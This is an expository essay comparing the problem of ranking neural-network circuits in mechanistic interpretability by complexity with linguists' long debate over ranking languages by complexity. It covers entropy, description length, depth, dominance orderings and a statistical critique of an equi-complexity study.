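# Ranking the internal mechanisms of neural networks by complexity, with the ranking of languages as a precedent

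## What it means to rank things by complexity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, and researchers search among them for mechanisms, which are parts of the network that each do an identifiable piece of the computation. Researchers would like to be able to say that one mechanism is more complicated than another. They can measure complexity in several ways, but they have not agreed on how to combine the measurements into one ranking.

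Linguists have had the same trouble ranking languages for decades. A Finnish noun, for example, changes its ending according to its role in the sentence. Miestamo (2017), in *Linguistic Diversity and Complexity*, counts 14 of these forms, called cases, compared with four in German. Mandarin words hardly change form, but every full syllable has a tone, a pitch pattern that distinguishes words, and Finnish has no tones. Mandarin also needs an extra word, called a classifier, between a number and a noun, and the choice of classifier can change the meaning. Gil, in *Numeral Classifiers*, gives the example of *sān zhī huā*, three flowers on their stalks, and *sān duǒ huā*, three blossoms without stalks. Çöltekin and Rama (2022), in *What do complexity measures measure?*, consider it hardly debatable that Mandarin has simpler word structure than Estonian, a close relative of Finnish, but they think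 it is probably impossible to sum up a whole language in a single number.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and isolated two mechanisms in them. One closes a quotation with the right kind of mark, and the other counts brackets to determine whether a list sits inside another list. The quotation mechanism has 12 components, 9 connections and two steps; the bracket mechanism has 7 components, 4 connections and three steps. The quotation mechanism is bigger, but Gao and colleagues call bracket counting the more complex task.

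### Networks, mechanisms and circuits

The models here are transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers. A *weight* is a number, set by training, that determines how strongly one quantity influences another. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Roughly, this function leaves large positive sums unchanged and keeps negative ones near zero. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer uses the output of earlier layers.

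A neuron processes one token position at a time. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each token, it scores the tokens so far for relevance and averages their contents, weighted by the scores. Heads and neurons exchange results through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token. Every layer takes its inputs from this list and adds its outputs to it. One entry in the list is a *residual channel*.

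A *circuit* is a mechanism in the form of a graph, with nodes for the working parts and edges for the weights between them. Researchers choose what counts as a node, and some treat a whole attention head as one. Gao and colleagues use much smaller nodes: each neuron, each channel inside an attention head, and each point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. By their rules, the simplest circuit with a neuron has three nodes (the neuron, one read and one write) and two edges.

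Comparing the complexity of circuits has practical uses. The same team wanted to know whether a network becomes easier to understand when training forces most of its weights to zero. Much of the evidence is that, among models about equally good at predicting text, the circuits in the mostly-zero networks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. Understanding three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, took the team about a researcher-day each, and the team warns that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. A ranking that researchers could trust would help them decide which circuits to spend time on, and would also help them grade explanations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats a good explanation as one that is both accurate and simple, and names the lack of a universal complexity metric as a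 significant obstacle to grading explanations automatically.

### Entropy, description length and depth

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode one outcome drawn from a probability distribution. If p is the probability of an outcome and the sum runs over all possible outcomes, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a good code can use much less than one bit for the usual result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

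Entropy belongs to distributions. A string of symbols sitting on a page has no entropy until someone decides how to get probabilities out of it, as a commenter pointed out under Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai's *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon* (2022), an essay on measures of structure. The decision can change the answer completely. In "ababab", half the symbols are a and half are b, so the bare frequencies give 1 bit per symbol, as for a fair coin. But anyone who has seen the previous symbol knows the next one. Conditional entropy takes this into account:

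H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

Here x is the previous symbol and y the next, and for a long run of "ab" the result is 0.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a stated code. Miestamo illustrates the idea with three strings of six letters. "Hahaha" shrinks to "3ha" and "hahhah" to "2hah", while "hrampf" has no regularity to exploit and stays at six characters. The ideal version of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the object and stops:

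K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }

where U is a programming language, q is a program in it and |q| is the length of q in bits.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that goes through all possible strings, shortest first, calls the first program on each, and prints the first string with a K above some enormous number, say a trillion bits. The two programs together would take up far less than a trillion bits (if not, a bigger number would work). They would therefore describe the string in fewer bits than its shortest description, which is impossible. People can still find an upper limit on K by compressing the object and counting the bits of the result and of the program that unpacks it. A better compression method might always lower that limit.

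K also depends on the choice of language, though only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a number c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x

This is because a program written in B will run in A if it is preceded by an interpreter for B, and the interpreter has a fixed length. A few thousand extra bits hardly matter for a string of a million symbols, but they can change the ranking of a string as short as "hrampf". In a language with a one-character command that prints "hrampf", that string would be the simplest of Miestamo's three. A circuit with nine edges is closer in size to "hrampf" than to the million symbols, so the theorem is little help in comparing small circuits.

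For a network, one must also choose what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations (the numbers that pass through it on a given input), of the parameters it uses on that input, and of the computation itself. Researchers want a short description of the computation, but the paper's method minimises the length of a description of the parameters, which it calls "merely a proxy measure".

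Depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. In a graph of operations without loops, an input has depth 0, and any other node v has

d(v) = 1 + max d(u)

where the maximum runs over the nodes u that feed into v. The depth of the whole graph is the largest d in it, or in other words its longest chain of dependent steps. Size and depth can come apart. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions however one goes about it. With a running total each addition waits for the one before, and the depth is seven; adding in pairs, then adding the pairs of results, brings it down to three. Sentences have a depth as well, in the number of clauses that sit inside one another. "The report that the minister who resigned had signed has vanished" has two levels of embedding.

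### Three strings on which the measures disagree

Three strings of a million symbols each serve as examples: a record of fair coin flips, the first binary digits of pi, and "ab" repeated. A string's depth is the longest chain of steps in producing it from a short description.

| String | Entropy of the next symbol, given the few before it | Description length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 bit | about a million bits | minimal: copy each symbol |
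| Binary digits of pi | about 1 bit | a short program | large: each digit needs a long calculation |
| "ababab…" | 0 bits | a very short program | minimal: odd places a, even places b |

The record of coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. But producing the record from its description takes little computation, because the description already contains each symbol and the program only has to copy them.

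Pi is harder to rank. Its binary digits look like coin flips when examined a few at a time, since zeros and ones are about equally common and the preceding digits don't help predict the next one. Yet a page of code can produce all of them. The code has to sum a series to great precision, and if it keeps a running total, the chain of dependent steps grows with the number of digits. Adding the terms in pairs shortens the chain, as it did for the eight numbers, but it is still longer than the chain for copying. "Ababab" is low in all three columns, provided the entropy takes the previous symbol into account.

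Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai add a string that mixes order and chance: a 0, then a 1, then a coin flip, repeated for a million places. Zeros and ones are equally frequent, so entropy computed from those frequencies alone is at its maximum and misses the pattern. Kolmogorov complexity includes the pattern, but the part of the program that captures it is tiny beside the roughly third of a million bits that store the coin flips. They conclude that both measures are misleading about structure. That conclusion is too strong for entropy, as another commenter, Adam Scherlis, explained. Standard practice conditions on the preceding symbols, which can be used to determine the position in the pattern, so that only every third symbol is uncertain. The entropy is then a third of a bit per symbol on average, which is correct. But this still measures how much chance the string contains, and someone studying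 a mechanism usually wants to know how elaborate the pattern is. To address this problem in grammar, Miestamo borrows the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's "effective complexity", which counts only the description of the regularities.

### Rankings with gaps

A *total order* ranks every pair of objects. For example, height gives a total order of people. Of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other, and if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. A *partial order* keeps that last property but leaves some pairs unordered.

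Several measures together yield a partial order through *dominance*. Object A dominates object B if A scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one:

mᵢ(A) ≥ mᵢ(B) for every measure i, and mⱼ(A) > mⱼ(B) for some measure j

The coin flips and the digits of pi both dominate "ababab", but neither dominates the other, because the coin flips have the longer description and pi has the greater depth. They are not tied either. If the record of coin flips is made a tenth longer, the new record dominates the old one, but it still neither dominates pi nor is dominated by it. If the old record and pi were tied, the longer record would rank above pi too. The two Python circuits are also incomparable, because one has more nodes and edges and the other has an extra step.

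More measures usually mean more gaps. If three measures were unrelated and free of ties, one member of a random pair would dominate the other a quarter of the time. With eight, this would happen in one pair out of 128. The more strongly the measures rise and fall together, the fewer gaps they leave.

Filling a gap in the ranking requires deciding how many extra edges are worth one extra step. Measures are *incommensurable* when they share no unit that fixes such an exchange rate, so that choosing a rate is a further decision. Measures can be incommensurable even when their units have the same name. Entropy and description length are both given in bits, but entropy is an average per outcome and description length is a total for one object.

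Some linguists argue that because complexity has no units, it is meaningless to call one language more complex than another. In *Complexity in Language and in Law*, Sampson (2017) finds this argument persuasive but mistaken, and uses a parallel with the history of legal systems to show that such comparisons can make sense without units like those of physics. Dominance supports part of this view, because it can rank some pairs without converting bits into steps. For example, "ababab" is simpler than the digits of pi at any conversion rate. Dominance can't rank pairs in which one item is simpler in bits and the other in steps.

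### Complexity and difficulty

In ordinary speech, "complex" can mean that a thing has many interlocking parts or that people find it hard. Miestamo (2008), in *Grammatical Complexity in a Cross-Linguistic Perspective*, calls the first the absolute approach and the second the relative approach, and asks of the second, "complex to whom?" The answer matters because the same construction can be harder for the speaker but easier for the listener. French speakers, for example, do extra work when they put both *ne* and *pas* around a verb to negate it, but the doubling may help their listeners.

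The two senses of complexity rank Finnish and Mandarin in opposite orders. The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which trains American diplomats, allows its students about 44 weeks to reach a professional standard in Finnish and 88 weeks in Mandarin, but Finnish has more noun cases. The institute's figures come from 70 years of teaching and are useful for planning courses, but they apply to people who start from English, and a Cantonese speaker would need different ones. Danish, which the institute places in a group of languages more similar to English, takes 24 weeks.

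Interpretability also has both quantities. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* splits the effort of explaining a model into two parts. The effort of describing how the model breaks down into components depends only on the model, while the effort of making sense of those components depends on who is interpreting them. Gao and colleagues use the number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability, but say it is only a proxy. An edge count is a property of the circuit, as the number of noun cases is a property of a language, while the researcher-day spent on each circuit depends on the person studying it, as the 44 weeks do.

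Miestamo proposes using "complexity" for the object and "cost" or "difficulty" for the user, because neither entails the other. He expects the two to go together in many cases, but leaves it to experiments on language users to find out how often. Finding out whether circuits with more edges take people longer to understand would likewise require timing several researchers on many circuits.

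## Why linguists have many measures and no overall ranking

### The claim that all languages are equally complex

The American linguist Charles Hockett made a short remark about complexity in his 1958 textbook, *A Course in Modern Linguistics*, that linguists were still quoting fifty years later. Hockett conceded that complexity is hard to measure objectively, but had the impression that all languages have grammars of about equal total complexity. The total covers morphology, the structure of words (such as Finnish case endings), and syntax, the arrangement of words in sentences. Hockett argued that all languages "have about equally complex jobs to do", and that what a language does not do in its morphology it must do in its syntax. Fox, a Native American language, has more complex morphology than English, so it ought to have simpler syntax, and Hockett reported that it does.

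Part of the appeal of this idea was moral. Earlier scholars had ranked languages by how advanced they were and had found the most advanced structures in Europe (Miestamo 2017). *A linguistic axiom challenged* (Sampson 2009) suggests that their successors wanted to show that no people speaks a primitive language, and that they equated greater complexity with greater merit. They did not need to claim that all languages are equally complex. Edward Sapir had already written in 1921 that both simple and complex languages occur at every level of civilisation, which is enough to show that a language's complexity does not reflect how advanced its speakers' culture is.

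Hockett's argument is also weak in itself, because it is hard to say what job all grammars do. In Kwakiutl, a language of Canada's Pacific coast, a speaker who reports that a man is sick without having seen him must also express whether the news comes from hearsay, evidence or a dream. English grammar doesn't require this. Either the two grammars have different jobs, or we must define the job so loosely that we can't use it to predict how complex a grammar has to be.

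The evidence was a single pair of languages, and other pairs suggest the opposite. Sampson reports that Ilona Koutny, a native speaker of Hungarian, remarked that Hungarian has more complex morphology than English and syntax at least as complex. A more extreme case is Archi, a language with about a thousand speakers in one village in the Caucasus. An Archi verb has about 1.5 million forms, by one linguist's count. English syntax would have to be extraordinarily complex to make up for that, but it seems rather simple to Sampson.

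In 1998, on a mailing list for historical linguists, Isidore Dyen defended the theory that any change that complicates one part of a language must simplify another, and the reverse. Replying in *Complexity in language*, Kusters (1998) pointed to many documented changes that had clearly made languages simpler, but he saw that Dyen could always answer that the missing complexity had turned up "somewhere" in the grammar, the sounds, the meanings or the habits of conversation. No observation can refute that answer, since nobody has measured all of these. Kusters concluded that the theory is either unfalsifiable or false. He also asked what mechanism could keep a language's total complexity constant. If it is the capacity of the brain, it is hard to explain how some people can speak two languages.

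DeLancey (1998) had made a broader objection on the same list a few months earlier, in *complexity measures*. DeLancey wrote that without a way to quantify overall complexity, the claim that languages are equally complex is meaningless. This objection also threatens the claim that some languages are more complex overall, which seems to need the same measure.

### McWhorter's comparison of creoles with other languages

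John McWhorter proposed a measure of grammatical complexity in his 2001 article *The World's Simplest Grammars Are Creole Grammars*. A creole is a language that grew out of contact between groups with no common language, often on colonial plantations. Miestamo (2006), in *On the Feasibility of Complexity Metrics*, lists McWhorter's four criteria. By these criteria, one grammar is more complex than another to the extent that it has more marked (roughly, unusual) speech sounds, needs more rules of syntax, grammatically expresses finer distinctions of meaning, and uses more inflection (changes in the form of a word). McWhorter counts inflection mainly because it tends to bring irregularities. In his view, a language that adds perfectly regular endings is no more complex than one that expresses the same meanings with separate words.

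McWhorter compared Saramaccan, a creole of Suriname, with Tsez, from the Caucasus, and Lahu, from China and Southeast Asia. Saramaccan was simpler than both by all four criteria, so Tsez and Lahu each dominate it, and McWhorter never had to decide whether a rule of syntax counts for more than a speech sound. Miestamo accepts the result, provided the four criteria cover enough of grammar.

Newmeyer (2021), in *Complexity and Relative Complexity in Generative Grammar*, endorses an objection by Enoch Aboh and Michel DeGraff, who compare the lists of features used to score the complexity of languages to laundry lists with no theory behind them. They add that the lists consist mostly of visible markings on words, of kinds relatively rare in the European and West African languages from which the Caribbean creoles arose. If so, a creole could get a low score because of its ancestry, and adding more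 features of the same kind would only repeat the bias. Agreement among the features is good evidence only if the choice of features did not favour one side.

McWhorter later reduced the criteria to three: overspecification (marking distinctions that many languages leave to context), the number of rules that turn underlying forms into spoken ones, and irregularity. Miestamo finds overspecification hard to apply because it depends on which distinctions communication requires, and hardly any grammatical distinction occurs in every language. McWhorter used the metric to show a large difference between creoles and other languages, and doubted that there was much point in using such a metric to rank the languages of the world.

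### Why a global measure is hard to build

Miestamo distinguishes *local* complexity, the complexity of one domain of a language, such as its tenses, from *global* complexity, the complexity of the whole language. This distinction is separate from the one between absolute complexity, a property of the system, and relative complexity, the difficulty for its users. The absolute complexity of a single domain can be easy to measure. For example, Kwaza, a language of Brazil, has 34 phonemes (speech sounds that distinguish words) and Tauya, a language of Papua New Guinea, has 18, so Kwaza's set of phonemes is more complex.

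A global measure would have to cover every part of a grammar, and no list of criteria does. Miestamo calls this the problem of *representativity*. Linguists who compare many languages have to rely on published grammars, which leave out much of the variation among speakers and styles, and no linguist could work through every detail of even a modest sample. Miestamo thinks that a good selection of domains may still be enough to reveal large differences. It can't settle close cases, where the domains left out might reverse the result. Defenders of equal complexity can also argue that a language that seems simpler makes up for it somewhere in the parts that weren't measured.

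Even complete grammars of every language would not solve the problem of *comparability*. Suppose linguists compare Finnish and Mandarin only by their cases and tones. Finnish has 14 cases and no tones, and Mandarin has four main tones and no cases. Finnish is more complex if a tone counts as much as three cases, but Mandarin is if a tone counts as much as four. The ranking changes at three and a half, and no fact about either language determines whether a tone should count for more or less than that.

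The same problem arises within each criterion. One of McWhorter's criteria is distinctions of meaning, but some languages mark many tenses, others mark many aspects (such as whether an action is complete or still going on), and others have elaborate sets of words for "this" and "that". Miestamo asks how many tense distinctions would equal how many aspectual ones. He considers this problem more serious than representativity, and perhaps insoluble.

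Guy Deutscher, in *"Overall complexity": a wild goose chase?* (2009), concludes that the complexity of a language is a vector and not a number. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, one for each domain:

c(L) = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

In the example above, Finnish is (14, 0) and Mandarin is (0, 4). Linguists can compare the two lists entry by entry, but to get a single total for each language, they would have to decide how much weight to give each entry. They couldn't determine those weights by counting cases and tones more carefully. Deutscher therefore considers it meaningless to say either that languages differ in overall complexity or that they don't.

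One way to get a common unit is to measure difficulty instead. Miestamo grants that if scientists knew everything about how the brain learns and processes language, they could in principle add up the difficulty of every part of a grammar. The Foreign Service Institute's course lengths are a crude version of this total, since they include the time students needed for cases, tones and everything else they had to learn. Course length gives a ranking of any two languages, unless they tie, but only for the kind of student the institute teaches.

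Kusters, in *Complexity in linguistic theory, language learning and language change*, prefers a relative definition of complexity for work on subjects such as language contact and learning. He measures a language's complexity by how difficult it is for adult learners. That makes sense for studying how migration and trade simplify languages, since adults who learn a language imperfectly are a likely cause. Miestamo replies that adult learners are a marginal group for most languages, whereas every language has, or has had, speakers, hearers and children who learn it. These groups find different things hard, and most constructions haven't been tested in experiments. He therefore recommends absolute measures of particular domains.

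### Conflicts within a single domain

To make such measures comparable across languages, Miestamo starts from a function that many languages express, such as tense or negation, and applies two principles. The first, Fewer Distinctions, is that a language is simpler in a domain if its grammar distinguishes fewer meanings there. Hdi, a language of Cameroon and Nigeria, has three tenses, one past and two futures. Nasioi, a language of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, has at least six, including three pasts. Nasioi is therefore more complex in the number of tenses it distinguishes, although Hdi's three tenses might still interact with the rest of its grammar in more complicated ways.

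Under the second principle, One-Meaning–One-Form, a language expresses its distinctions most simply when each meaning has exactly one form, and every departure from this makes the description longer. Kiowa, a Native American language, negates a verb with both a separate word and a suffix, so a grammar of Kiowa has to list two forms for one meaning. Koyraboro Senni, a language of Mali, uses one negative word for completed actions and another for actions in progress, so a grammar has to explain when to use each.

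The two principles can conflict within a single domain. In *The Fate of Complex Languages*, Kusters (2003) compares the verbs of Classical Arabic with those of three modern varieties, using close equivalents of the two principles that he calls economy and transparency. A Classical Arabic verb has a root of consonants, such as s-k-n for "dwell", and the vowels between them help to express meanings such as the passive. Najdi Arabic, spoken in a fairly isolated region of Saudi Arabia, is simpler in that it has lost two distinctions that the classical verb marked, the dual (for exactly two people) and mood. But it has also acquired sound rules that change or delete vowels, so that the classical *sakana* ("he dwelt") and *sakanat* ("she dwelt") have become *sikan* and *skanat*. This makes Najdi more complex in another way, because the vowels are now a much less reliable guide to the meaning.

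Moroccan Arabic has lost more distinctions than Najdi and expresses the remaining ones more clearly. Nubi, an Arabic creole that developed in army camps in Sudan and later in Uganda, has lost every category of the classical verb, though it has since gained a marker for actions in progress and a tone for the passive. By both criteria, Nubi is simpler than Moroccan, and Moroccan is simpler than both Classical and Najdi. The criteria therefore order five of the six possible pairs, all except Classical and Najdi. That is much better than we could expect from a global comparison, but one pair remains unordered even though this comparison covers only four closely related varieties, one domain and two criteria.

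Other linguists have proposed measures that cover different parts of a language. Patrick Juola compressed translations of the same text with an ordinary zip program and used the compressed size as a measure. Miestamo points out that such a program finds repeated strings of letters, so it captures some word structure but little syntax. Theresa Biberauer and colleagues count the choices a child must make to settle the grammar of a language. In their preliminary figures, which Newmeyer reports, Japanese scores 1.6, Mohawk 1.8, Mandarin and Basque 2, and English 3. A measure based on word forms would put Mohawk far above English, since one Mohawk verb can express what takes a sentence in English. The index from Biberauer and colleagues gives each language a single number, but it is not a global measure because it covers only the structure of words and sentences, not sounds or vocabulary.

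### How the analysis affects the count

Linguists have to decide what the parts of a language are before they can count them. In *Why Does Language Complexity Resist Measurement?*, Joseph (2021) argues that these decisions are the main obstacle to measurement. Linguists decide what is normal in a language, which speakers to follow and which forms to treat as exceptions, but they tend not to admit making these judgements because they regard their work as pure description.

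Joseph's clearest example is a comparison of pronouns by the sociolinguist Peter Trudgill. !Ora, a South African language that is extinct or nearly so, has 31 personal pronouns, compared with eight in French and seven in Standard English. That would make the !Ora system 4.43 times as complex as the English one. But the English count leaves out *one*, *y'all* and the other plural forms of "you" that are common outside the standard language. The French count leaves out *on*, the usual word for "we" in speech. Counting *one* and a plural "you" gives English nine pronouns and lowers the ratio to 3.44. Newer pronouns for people who are neither male nor female would lower it again, if linguists agreed to count them.

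None of this changes the order, since !Ora still has far more pronouns than English. The same is true of another of Joseph's examples, which comes from the work of Johanna Nichols. Mongolian nouns have one declension (a set of endings) and no genders, while Russian nouns have five declensions and three genders. If declensions and genders count equally, Russian is eight times as complex, and if a gender counts half as much as a declension, the ratio is 6.5. Russian is more complex under any weighting because it has more of both. Nichols calls this kind of count neither very accurate nor satisfactory, but uses it because it is straightforward and seems to correlate reasonably well with better measures.

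Sometimes the choice of what to count reverses the order. The Latin ending *-ibus* in *hominibus*, "from the men", expresses the plural and the case together, and the same form can mean "to the men". Turkish uses two endings for "from the men", *-lar* for the plural and *-dan* for "from". Turkish is therefore more complex to a linguist who counts endings, but Latin is to one who asks how clearly each form corresponds to a meaning, as Trudgill does.

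It can also be unclear whose language to measure. In Classical Arabic, the numbers from three to ten take the feminine form with a masculine noun and the masculine form with a feminine noun, and other rules apply from eleven upwards. Many people who learn Arabic as adults ignore these rules, and listeners generally still understand them. A grammar of what educated native speakers say would have to include the rules, but a grammar of what speakers need in order to be understood might not. Joseph thinks that linguists could make real progress by stating such choices openly and applying them to every language in a comparison. That would help with the pronouns and the Arabic numbers, but it would not settle how to weigh cases against tones.

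Researchers who count the parts of a circuit make the same kind of choice when they decide how large a node is, and two teams with different rules will report different sizes for the same mechanism.

### Whether comparison needs a unit

Newmeyer's article concerns generative grammar, the school founded by Noam Chomsky, which holds that humans share an inborn capacity for grammar. Generative grammarians disagree about whether languages differ in complexity. Some believe that the shared capacity makes all languages equally complex. Others conclude that complexity can differ, because languages differ in their irregular and peripheral constructions, which children have to learn one by one. Still others think complexity is too poorly defined to support either claim. Newmeyer comes closest to this third position and considers it most prudent to remain agnostic about whether languages differ in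 overall complexity, because nobody has come close to a metric that could rank entire languages.

Sampson grants that there may never be a metric for the complexity of languages, but denies that we must therefore be agnostic about how they compare. His example is English common law, in which judges follow the precedents of earlier cases and set new ones where no rule applies. He thinks anyone who knows the history will find it obvious that the law was far more complex in the nineteenth century than in the thirteenth, yet nobody can say how many times more complex it was. Counting precedents would not work, because some are simple and others intricate, and no procedure determines which cases set a precedent. A new precedent can also make the law simpler by bringing several older ones under a single rule. Sampson argues that people can compare languages without a unit of complexity, just as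 they can compare legal systems without one.

Comparing the two states of English law seems to refute the charge that all such comparisons are meaningless, since one sound comparison without a unit is enough to do so. The example also goes a little beyond dominance. Judges sometimes simplify, so some parts of the law may have become simpler by the nineteenth century, but historians would presumably still call the whole more complex because it had grown so much elsewhere. Miestamo similarly says that one language is perhaps more complex overall if it is more complex in "all (or nearly all)" of the domains examined.

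But the example is unusually easy, because the later system grew out of the earlier one over six hundred years, mainly by adding to it. Sampson sets aside the civil law of continental Europe, which rests on written codes, as less relevant to his purpose. Comparing nineteenth-century English law with the French civil code would have been a harder test, because one system might have more precedents and the other more written articles, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about which was more complex. Sampson's argument provides no way to settle that disagreement, and he does not claim that it does. Like Hockett, he relies on a shared impression. His is more convincing because the difference between his two systems is so large, but it would be less convincing for systems that were more alike or differed in more directions.

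The analogy therefore supports ordering the clear cases but gives no reason to expect an order for every pair. Newmeyer's caution still applies to the clear cases, because a language that dominates another on every listed criterion can stop dominating it when someone adds a domain the list left out. Among circuits, the closest parallel to Sampson's example is a circuit and a larger one built by adding parts to it. The quotation and bracket circuits are more like English law and the French code, because neither grew out of the other or dominates it.

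## What happened when linguists compared their measures

At a workshop in Freiburg in 2019, seven research teams measured the complexity of the same collections of texts, each with measures of its own choice. Bentz, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2022) compared the results in *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages*. Like Deutscher, they treated a language's complexity as a list of numbers, rather than trying to pick the right measure. They used the lists to test Hockett's two claims, that languages with complex morphology have simple syntax and that languages have about the same total complexity.

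The teams proposed 42 measures, and Bentz and colleagues kept 28 after dropping 14 that duplicated others or had too many missing values. Six of the 28 measure morphology in 49 languages that have a translation of the Bible. The other 22, half on morphology and half on syntax, cover 44 languages with *treebanks*, collections of sentences in which annotators marked the grammar of each word and its links to other words. The two samples together contain 80 languages from 34 families, though 31 of the 44 treebank languages are Indo-European.

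### Four of the measures

The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The beginning of the gospel of Jesus Christ, the Son of God" has 12 words, eight of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. The same verse in Kalaallisut, the Inuit language of Greenland, has six words, all different, and a ratio of 1. English repeats "the" and "of" where Kalaallisut uses endings, so the ratio is a rough guide to morphology.

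*Inflectional entropy* compares the words of a text with their lemmas, or dictionary forms:

inflectional entropy = H(word forms) − H(lemmas)

Bentz and colleagues take six pronoun forms of a single lemma in Old Church Slavonic, a medieval Slavic language. If each form occurs once, the forms have an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits and the lemma has an entropy of 0, so the difference is 2.58 bits. The English translations are *they*, *them*, *she*, *they*, *it* and *their*, which are five forms of three lemmas. The forms have an entropy of 2.25 bits and the lemmas 1.25, so the difference is 1 bit.

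*Dependency length* is the distance between two grammatically linked words, counted as 1 for neighbours. One team measured it between possessor and possession, where it is 1 in "his patience" and, by their count, 4 in "the company's self-driven research strategy". Latin usually puts the two side by side, as in *regnum caelorum*, "kingdom of heavens", and averages close to 1. Mandarin averages about 3, partly because it usually puts the particle *de* between them.

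The *depth of subordinate clauses* is the average number of embedding levels in a treebank. A text with only the sentences "I think that he left" (one level) and "I think that she knows that he left" (two) would average 1.5.

These measures come in four different units. Bentz and colleagues standardised each one by subtracting its average across all the languages and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. One standard deviation of clause depth then counts as much as one standard deviation of inflectional entropy, but the size of each standard deviation depends on which languages are in the sample.

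### Which measures agreed

Bentz and colleagues compared the measures by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the languages in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The 22 measures form 231 pairs. In the treebanks, 43 pairs had statistically significant correlations, meaning correlations too strong to put down to chance. Of these, 29 were positive and 14 negative. The researchers could not show any relation for the remaining pairs, which were more than four in five.

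The measures agreed mostly with others in the same domain. Among the significant correlations, 12 of 14 between two measures of morphology were positive, as were 12 of 15 between two measures of syntax, but 11 of 16 between a measure of morphology and a measure of syntax were negative. (These counts add up to 45 instead of 43, so at least one is slightly off, but the pattern is clear.) The Bible translations yielded only two significant correlations, both positive. One linked the type-token ratio to *word information density*, which compares how many words languages need for the same text. A text that takes six words in Kalaallisut takes 13 in Thai, so the density of Kalaallisut is 13/6, or about 2.17, times that of Thai.

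The strongest trade-off was between the variety of a language's inflections and the distance from possessor to possession. Latin, Finnish and Basque have rich inflection and short distances, while English, Mandarin and Vietnamese have little inflection and longer distances. Bentz and colleagues see this as a real trade-off of the kind Hockett described. It also results partly from counting only separate words when measuring distance. The Latin ending *-orum* marks possession, as Mandarin *de* does, but it adds nothing to the distance because it is part of a word. Marking possession with an ending instead of a separate word can therefore raise the inflection measure and lower the distance measure.

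### Five pairs out of 946

Bentz and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare two languages overall. They pooled both languages' scores, ranked them from lowest to highest and added up the ranks for each language. They illustrate the method with two invented languages, shown here with the ranks in brackets.

| | Morphology 1 | Morphology 2 | Morphology 3 | Syntax 1 | Syntax 2 | Syntax 3 | Sum of ranks |
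|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | −5 (1) | −3 (3) | −4 (2) | 4 (10) | 1 (7) | 2 (8) | 31 |
| Language B | −1 (5) | 0 (6) | −2 (4) | 5 (11) | 3 (9) | 6 (12) | 47 |

The ranks from 1 to 12 add up to 78, so each language would get 39 on average if neither tended to score higher. If the ranks were assigned at random, a gap at least as wide as the one between 31 and 47 would occur 24% of the time (p = 0.24). Bentz and colleagues conclude that the two languages are roughly equal in overall complexity.

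But B scores higher than A on all six measures. B therefore dominates A, and its total is higher whatever positive weights the measures are given. The rank-sum test doesn't detect this because it pools the scores without regard to which measure each belongs to. A's syntax scores count in A's favour because they are higher than B's morphology scores. Comparing the languages one measure at a time gives a different result. If each measure were equally likely to favour either language, independently of the others, all six would favour the same one with probability 1/32 (p ≈ 0.03).

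Bentz and colleagues applied the rank-sum test to all 946 pairs of treebank languages and found a significant difference in five. Ancient Greek scored higher than Dutch, English, Italian and Norwegian, and Romanian differed from English. The researchers conclude that languages as different as Turkish and Mandarin are equally complex overall, and that a strong pressure seems to keep average complexity within a narrow range.

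Failing to find a difference between two things does not show that they are equal. To show that, researchers have to set the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and then show that the real difference is smaller. Bentz and colleagues did not do this. They also corrected for the number of tests, so even the most clearly different pair needed a p-value below 0.05/946, or about 0.00005. This correction is sensible for avoiding false claims of difference, but it also makes real differences easy to miss.

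Their own results show why "no significant difference" cannot mean "equal". The test found no significant difference between Ancient Greek and Vietnamese, or between Vietnamese and English. If both pairs were equal, Ancient Greek would equal English, but Ancient Greek and English are one of the five pairs that differed significantly. Vietnamese had the lowest median score of all 44 languages and Ancient Greek the highest. The amount of data may explain why the test found no significant difference between them. All six languages in the five pairs are among the 15 with more than one treebank, while Vietnamese has only one.

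Significant differences were also rare because a single language's scores were often widely scattered, even within one domain. Adding measures covers more of a language but makes its overall position less certain, a problem Bentz and colleagues compare to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Random numbers in place of the scores would also have produced almost no significant differences. The result is therefore what one would expect if languages were equally complex or if the measures had little in common.

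The differences within domains are more convincing. Bentz and colleagues report the size of each difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as large. Mandarin scored higher than Turkish in syntax (a difference of 0.72), and Turkish scored higher than Mandarin in morphology (0.55). None of the overall differences was above 0.5, so merging the two domains hid large differences within them.

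### Why trade-offs do not make the totals equal

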